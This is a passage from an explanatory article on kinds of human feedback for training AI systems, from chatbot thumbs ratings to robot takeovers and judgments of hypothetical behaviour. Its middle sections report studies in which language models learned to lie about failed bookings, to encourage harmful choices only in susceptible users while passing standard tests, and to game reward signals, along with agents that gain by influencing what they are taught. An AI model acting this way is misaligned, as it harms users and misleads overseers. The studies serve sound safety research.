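GPT-4o's users gave feedback before a release rather than in a five-hour loop, but the episode is still relevant to Cursor's argument. The A/B test before the full release gave no warning of the problem. It relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of reaction that the update had rewarded. User feedback then helped to reveal the problem within days of the full release. Cursor saw fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but this measure could have a similar weakness, since a model might lower it by learning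 to sound more reassuring about the same code. OpenAI now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far such training can go. They used simulated users because training a model to manipulate real people would be unethical and costly. Their policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the policy talked to the simulated users, and another language model produced the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the policy with KTO, a method that doesn't need comparisons because it learns from single answers marked good or bad.

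In the booking task, the tool for booking tickets returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like task, users wanted support for something harmful, such as returning to a drug, and the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the risks when someone was unsure about a harmful action. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned them too.

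At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is unrealistic for the therapy task, so Williams and colleagues repeated the task with only 2% of users rewarding that behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using descriptions of their character, much as a chatbot could use stored information about a user. The result held even when the descriptions did not call users gullible.

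A simple calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose good advice earns 1 point from ordinary users and 0 from susceptible ones, while encouragement earns 0 from ordinary users and 1 from susceptible ones.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.98 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 1.00 |

The third policy earns the most reward, so training favours it if the model can tell the two groups apart. To a developer who sees only the average, it looks like a small improvement on the second.

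Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Adding safety examples improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. The manipulative models often showed nothing unusual on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and showed no difference at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

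These experiments show what the training method can produce when some users reward harm, but not how many real users do so or how strongly. The researchers wrote the prompts that generated the users' reactions, and in the task about risky actions, users who took the harmful step always had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic.

### When an agent gains by changing what it is taught

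*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mathematically analyses an agent that learns its reward function from people while trying to maximise it. The agent is scored by whichever reward function it ends up with, so it can score higher by steering the learning process towards one that is easy to satisfy.

Suppose the search robot doesn't know whether its owner wants a quick look or a thorough search. A quick look earns 10 points if that is the owner's answer. A thorough search is harder and earns 1 point if that is the answer. The robot may ask once. If q is the probability that the owner says "quick look", the robot can expect

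$$10q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 9q$$

In the evening, the owner is equally likely to give either answer, so q is 0.5 and the robot's expected score is 5.5 points. When the owner is rushing out of the door, q is 0.9 and the expected score is 9.1. The robot will therefore ask during the rush, and would give up as much as 3.6 points to do so. It gains those points without searching better or learning more about what the owner wants.

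Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by the chance of learning each. For the process in the example to be unriggable, q would have to be the same at every time of day. The robot could then earn more only by searching well.

Even an unriggable process can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. There is still a 50% chance that the reward is for white winning and a 50% chance that it is for black winning, so the average reward function doesn't change. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

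A stronger condition, uninfluenceability, rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function is determined by facts about the world that the agent can't change, so its actions only help it discover those facts. The robot's question would meet this condition if the owner had already decided and gave the same answer whenever the robot asked. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse also holds, in terms of expected reward, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

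They demonstrated the incentives with a simulated agent that can ask its parents whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. Each move loses 0.1 points, and the mother's answer counts as correct. When the agent knew that she would say "banker", it still went to ask her and scored 9.5 points, though becoming a banker without asking would have scored 9.9. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither. Without an answer, it treated both careers as equally likely to be correct, so it valued becoming a banker at 4.9 points. Under the correct reward function, that choice scored −0.1, while becoming a doctor would have scored 0.9.

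Their remedy is to have the agent aim for what people would have taught it if it hadn't interfered. Suppose an agent must follow whatever instruction an envelope contains in an hour. It can write that instruction itself. It can't influence an instruction that is already in the envelope, and it gains nothing by tampering if it must follow what somebody would have written with the agent switched off. In the simulation, an agent that aimed for what the mother would have said earned the full 9.9 and 0.9 points.

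This remedy is hard to apply to live users, because no log records what they would have thought without the assistant. Using the assistant may also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define a good outcome in that case, and finds that each one either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

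The theory describes an agent that knows how its reward is learned and plans accordingly. The models that Williams and colleagues trained did not need to plan this way, because training reinforced whatever came before a thumbs-up. Their reward rule also stayed the same throughout, while the policy changed what it told users. But in both cases, the agent gains by influencing the source of its feedback.

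### Whether stored comparisons escape the problem

Nothing the policy does can change the labels in a fixed set of comparisons, so it cannot increase its reward by influencing the raters. It can still exploit errors in the reward model, as in the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

Stored user reactions offer the same protection and have the same limit. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million stored messages to predict which would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, each giving this prediction a different weight alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

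| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the stored data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because users often gave one at the end of a conversation. The third version sometimes said goodbye in every turn. Its 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, compared with about 2,080 extra goodbyes. Although the chatbot couldn't influence the stored reactions, it could imitate the situations in which people had given them. This version scored highest of the three in the live test, and the researchers found the goodbyes by reading its messages.

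Comparisons can also reflect earlier manipulation if a persuasive model wrote some of the answers. Paid raters are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answers, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Targeting becomes easier when raters converse with the model. Collecting new comparisons during training also lets the policy affect later labels. If its answers mislead raters in one batch, the next reward model will favour such answers, even though no policy planned to influence it.

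Meta's chatbot team uses models to predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but it uses these predictions only to help rank candidate answers when it selects training examples. The predictions largely agreed with the team's reward model for preferences. The team still leaves them out of the reward for reinforcement learning because users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and because the models could partly predict a thumbs-up from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer.

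## Which kind of feedback suits which form of human oversight?

The right kind of feedback depends on what the overseer can see, stop and revisit. A chatbot user who gives a thumbs-up usually sees only the finished answer. A paid rater can replay two clips as often as necessary, but only after the agent has acted. An operator beside a robot arm can watch it move and take the controls, but cannot review the movement later without a recording.

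The right kind of feedback for the search robot depends partly on whether it can practise in a simulated flat or only in the real one, where it could break a vase or roll off the balcony. It also depends on whether the owner can judge a search within seconds or only once it is over, whether they may want something different next month, and whether they may have to justify their judgments to somebody else.

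### Simulated training with paid raters

Mistakes in a simulator do no harm, so nobody has to watch for them live, and the software can record everything the agent does. Comparisons suit this setting well, preferably collected in batches during training.

A simulator can also improve the pairs being compared. A developer can return to a saved state and play out two different actions from there, so the clips differ only in what the agent did.

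Without a simulator, people can compare recorded clips instead. Shin and colleagues point out that producing new pairs normally requires running the robot or simulating the world accurately enough for a person to judge, whereas old clips only need to be replayed.

Real-time scores make sense in a simulator when the agent can learn within minutes and an observer can judge each action almost immediately, as in Bowling. For longer training, live scoring gives up the simulator's main advantage, speed.

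### A physical robot with an operator beside it

A real robot practises in real time and can damage things, so somebody usually has to be there anyway. If that person can steer the robot, taking over provides more information than giving a score. For example, a score of −1 marks forcing a drawer as wrong, while taking over also shows the robot how to open it.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, which later robot studies often use for comparison. The operator first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times with a 3D mouse, then spends about five minutes collecting some 1,200 examples of success and failure. These are used to train a classifier that rewards the robot only when it completes the task. During training, the operator takes over when the robot gets stuck or is heading toward a bad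 outcome, and then hands back control.

The system stores the operator's actions twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience. Each training batch takes half its data from each store, so human actions keep a strong influence even after the robot has practised for much longer. The robot learns from the final reward which actions work, so it doesn't have to imitate the operator and can find a faster method.

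HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, including assembling a shelf and fitting a car dashboard with two arms. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but threading a timing belt took 6. Policies trained only by imitation averaged about 50% success, with a similar amount of human data on most tasks. On the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plot human takeovers, the robots no longer needed any by the end of training.

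The researchers tested training without takeovers on three tasks, and the takeovers clearly mattered on two of them. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the robot inserted a memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard. The demonstrations were enough for the third task, flipping an object in a pan, which is hard to correct in real time.

Two other teams got much worse results from HIL-SERL. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it averaged 58% success on five robot tasks. In *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), its success rates on five other tasks ranged from 0% to 16.7%. Both teams were promoting their own methods and used different robots and tasks from the original study, so their figures don't contradict the original ones. But a lab that adopts HIL-SERL may not reach 100%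 success after two hours.

The operator's timing may be part of the explanation. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that timing significantly affected how well HIL-SERL learned, and that letting the robot explore safely was often better than helping it frequently. In the paper's procedure, the operator demonstrates the whole task only after five failures in a row, although people can't follow this strictly in practice. Luo and colleagues also advise against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the algorithm then overestimates the value of the situations along the way, which can make training unstable.

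### Turning a takeover into comparisons

HIL-SERL learns from what the operator did but does not directly use the objection behind it. Mo and colleagues do use it, by storing each takeover as a comparison. In one of their experiments, a robot arm learned to press a bell. The operator wanted it to approach from above, but the reward depended only on success. Without the comparisons, the arm learned to reach the bell quickly but often moved sideways near it, which risks tipping the bell over. With the comparisons, which captured the operator's preference, it learned to approach from above.

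Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get several comparisons from each takeover. Once a second, their system predicts where the agent will be over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action, and draws this path on the operator's screen. If the path leads to a crash, the operator can take over before the agent gets there. After a takeover, the method assumes that the operator would prefer the same correction in the next few predicted situations, and stores a comparison for each.

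This assumption becomes less reliable further into the future. If a parked car blocks the road, steering left may still be right 0.4 seconds later, but after a full second it may take the agent into oncoming traffic. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent's shortfall from the human's performance grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon + \delta_{\text{labels}}} + \delta_{\text{states}}$$

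Here ε measures the policy's error in fitting the comparisons, δ_labels measures how far the assumed preferences are from the operator's real ones, and δ_states measures how much the situations in the comparisons differ from those the agent meets. Looking further ahead reduces δ_states but increases δ_labels. In the driving experiments, looking four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

With a human operator, training a simulated car took 12 minutes, and the person controlled 2,900 of the 10,000 steps. The trained car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best older method, which needed 4,900 human-controlled steps. In another test, with a program as the operator, removing the comparisons reduced success from 81% to 42%. Success was 36% when the policy imitated the preferred actions in the predicted situations but ignored the rejected ones, so knowing what the operator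 had rejected was important. All these tests were in simulation, and the method assumes that the operator always knows the right correction.

Takeovers, like real-time scores, suffer from delay. According to *GAINS* (2026), takeover signals are often late and inconsistent when a robot acts many times a second. ReF-HIL lowers the estimated value of up to ten robot actions in the second before each takeover. As with TAMER's delay window, a slower operator could cause it to penalize the wrong actions. Showing the predicted path should help by giving the operator more time to react.

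### When the operator can't make the correction

*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) compared scores with corrections in a study with 12 people. Each policy began with ten demonstrations, and then a participant trained it on a simulated robot arm for 16 to 29 minutes. With scores, people marked behaviour as good or bad, and the policy imitated only the good steps. With corrections, they steered the arm, and the policy imitated both the corrections and the steps that nobody had corrected. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

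| Task | Demonstrations only | Scores | Corrections | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 78 | 81 | 88 | 92 |
| Push a button | 25 | 41 | 92 | 94 |
| Take the lid off a pan | 28 | 42 | 80 | 91 |
| Unplug a charger | 20 | 32 | 81 | 90 |

Scores alone added much less than corrections, and the resulting policies were too unsafe to try on a real robot. Other ways of using scores may work better, because here a bad score only removed a step from the training data, whereas TAMER and COACH also learn from punishment.

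Adding scores to corrections helped on all four tasks, though the gains were small compared with the variation between people. Participants gave a bad score when they couldn't rescue an attempt, for instance because the arm had pushed an object off the table. On a real robot, the combination reached 78% to 98% success after 18 to 41 minutes of training, and the operator corrected at most 16% of the steps.

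Some movements are too fast for live correction. One of the HIL-SERL robots, for example, learned to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Luo and colleagues gave it 30 demonstrations, then let it learn from the results of its own attempts. It succeeded every time after 75 minutes of training.

### Dangerous states that the agent must not visit

A takeover prevents harm only if the operator reacts in time, and a score doesn't prevent it at all. If the search robot could roll off the balcony, it would have to fall to learn to avoid the edge by ordinary trial and error.

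Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed having people judge behaviour before it happens. Their method, ReQueST, works in four steps:

1. A model of the environment learns from recorded behaviour to predict what follows each action.
2. The method uses this model to generate hypothetical trajectories.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns from the labels. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the person is satisfied.
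4. The agent acts in the real environment, using both models to plan.

The hypothetical trajectories are of four kinds. Those with the highest predicted reward can expose reward hacking, because the person sees what the reward model scores highly. Those with the lowest provide examples of danger. The other two kinds are trajectories on which several reward models disagree and trajectories unlike any that the person has labelled. To generate each kind, the method maximises

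$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

where J measures how well trajectory τ meets the chosen aim and p is its probability under the environment model. A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic. A small one allows unusual situations, which may teach the reward model more but can be hard for a person to interpret.

This could fix the problem in the Pong example, where none of the clips showed a scored point. If the environment model can generate the missing behaviour, the rater doesn't have to wait for the policy to produce it.

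Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task. The agent trained from one corner of a square, then started its test runs from the opposite corner, near a trap. When the labels came only from behaviour in the training environment, the reward model didn't learn about the trap, and the agent got caught in 75% of test runs. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe position, and the agent never got caught. The test was easy because the method could query any point in the square and a program labelled each one perfectly.

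In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the program with paid contractors and the square with a 3D simulation. The agent had a first-person camera view and had to eat three apples without falling off a platform. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the environment model. Contractors then spent ten hours drawing reward curves over 700 hypothetical clips.

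A standard algorithm trained on the true reward learned to eat all three apples, but it fell more than 900 times even in the best case. The ReQueST agent ate two on average, and random movement ate one. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring. The agent was about as safe when the researchers repeated the training without the trajectories that contained falls, so the environment model didn't need recordings of accidents.

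In another version, the distance between two blocks on the platform determined the reward signal. The standard algorithm learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high without getting any apples. Only the ReQueST agents could do the task, because their reward came from people's judgments of the clips, and people had marked contact with the blocks as bad.

The type of judgment also mattered. With good, neutral and unsafe labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because an apple disappeared in only about ten of the first 500 clips. The reward curves also gave credit for getting closer to an apple, which made many more clips informative. But an agent trained only on these curves would stop beside an apple, so Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus for eating it, and people's judgments supplied only part of the final reward.

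ReQueST needs people who can explore the environment safely and recognise danger. There should also be warning signs before harm occurs. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so there may be no close call to label beforehand. All these tests were in simulation, and the method may need far more exploration in a real flat.

Most of that exploration wouldn't need repeating if the owner's goals changed because, as Reddy and colleagues note, the same environment model can serve many tasks. For the apple task, a new goal might require only another ten hours of judging. When even supervised trials would be too dangerous, the developer could also use the learned model to check a policy trained from a fixed set of comparisons, by first watching how it behaves there. However, any error in the model could hide a real danger.

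### Tasks whose quality shows only at the end

The owner can't judge within seconds whether the robot has searched thoroughly. A score given halfway through is partly a guess about the outcome. Waiting for a success signal at the end avoids the guess, but that signal doesn't show which steps helped.

Takeovers can also cause mistakes to be rewarded. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action 30 steps before success receives 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, of the final reward, even if it was the mistake that forced the operator to take over and rescue the attempt.

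Liu and colleagues use takeovers as comparisons to correct this. They first train a model on demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, and use it to find where progress started to fall before a takeover. The method then compares the estimated values, Q, of the robot's action and the operator's action at the takeover. It lowers the learning target for each step in the bad stretch by

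$$\omega \max\{Q(s,a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{human}}),\ 0\}$$

The weight ω rises to 1 towards the end of the stretch. If the estimate is 0.8 for the robot's action and 0.6 for the operator's, the estimates conflict with the operator's choice, and the target for the last step falls by 0.2. If the operator's action already has the higher estimate, the target does not change.

On five real-robot tasks, the method raised average success from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% and cut training from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. The operator's share of the steps fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. Multiplying each task's share by its training time gives an average of roughly 40 minutes of steering with HIL-SERL and 24 with the new method. The operator still had to watch the robot between takeovers.

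ReF-HIL learns from the operator's successes as well as objections. It uses successful human runs to estimate how much reward should follow from each situation, and penalises the main value estimates when they fall below this level. This gives the robot some guidance on early steps before it can finish the task by itself. In the hardest test, the robot had to route two branches of a cable and received a success signal only when both were in place. It succeeded in 95.0% of attempts, compared with 46.7% without the human-based estimates and at most 5% with older methods. On all five tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes, and its final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%.

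A cable attempt lasted at most 20 seconds (200 steps at ten steps a second), though roboticists call these tasks long. The results are therefore weak evidence about work that takes hours, such as writing a computer program or a report. Comparing finished work in batches seems more suitable for such tasks, because raters need time to read and test the work. They should also judge intermediate stages when they can recognise progress, as with the 20-switch lock.

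### Judgments that other people can check

An overseer may have to defend a judgment later, for example after an accident. If the developer keeps both clips and the instructions, the record of a comparison contains nearly everything the rater based the answer on. Another person can then answer the same question without knowing the first answer. If an answer turns out to be wrong, the developer can remove it and refit the reward model.

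Such checks can be cheap when the clips are short. Suppose 2% of the comparisons wrongly favour a clip in which the robot breaks something. A random sample of 150 comparisons contains at least one of them with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$$

At four seconds per comparison, checking the sample takes ten minutes.

A live score is harder to check than an offline comparison, even with a video. A reviewer who watches the recording later may connect the score with the wrong moment, and doesn't share the original observer's expectations of the agent. If the reviewer gives a different score, the original observer may have been careless, or may have seen the agent do much worse an hour earlier. Recording the exact time of each score and the policy version would help, but the reviewer still couldn't fully reproduce the original judgment.

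The record of a takeover shows the situation, the action the operator rejected, and the action the operator took instead. But the robot never carried out the rejected action, so a reviewer can't see whether it would have caused harm. A sufficiently accurate simulator could play it out afterwards.

The argument for auditing comparisons is based on what each record contains rather than on experiments measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Agreement between raters doesn't prove that a judgment is right, because both can take the same shortcut, as some contractors may have done in the 2019 summarisation experiment.

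Live feedback can correct the policy while the owner is still watching, instead of after the next batch. Developers can combine it with offline comparisons. The operator takes over when necessary, the system records the session, and other people later compare clips from it. If their choices conflict with the operator's, the developer can investigate before training continues.

### Matching the feedback to the setting

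In the table, "experiment" means that researchers tested that kind of feedback in a similar setting, and "argument" means that the choice is based on reasoning without such a test.

| Condition | Suitable feedback | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings cover the behaviour needed, and the goal is stable | Fixed comparisons | Experiment, mostly with programs as raters: Shin and colleagues |
| A simulator is available, and the policy keeps reaching new behaviour | Comparisons in batches | Experiment, mostly with programs or AI models as raters |
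| Mistakes are harmless, quality is visible within seconds, and the agent learns in minutes | Real-time scores | Experiment in a few games |
| An operator can steer a real robot and react in time | Takeovers with a success signal | Experiment: Luo and colleagues |
| The operator sees mistakes but can't always correct them | Takeovers with good/bad scores | Experiment: Chisari and colleagues |
| People recognise the danger, but the agent must not meet it while learning | Batches of judgments on hypothetical behaviour | Experiment in simulation: Rahtz and colleagues; argument for real robots |
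| Success shows only at the end of a robot task lasting seconds | Takeovers, also used as comparisons | Experiment: Liu and colleagues |
| Quality shows only after hours of work | Batches of comparisons of finished work and of its stages | Argument |
| The goal changes between tasks, but the recordings still cover it | New comparisons of the stored behaviour | Small experiment: Shin and colleagues |
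| The goal changes while the owner is watching | Real-time scores or takeovers | Argument |
| Other people must be able to check the judgments | Fixed comparisons or batches, with the clips kept | Argument |
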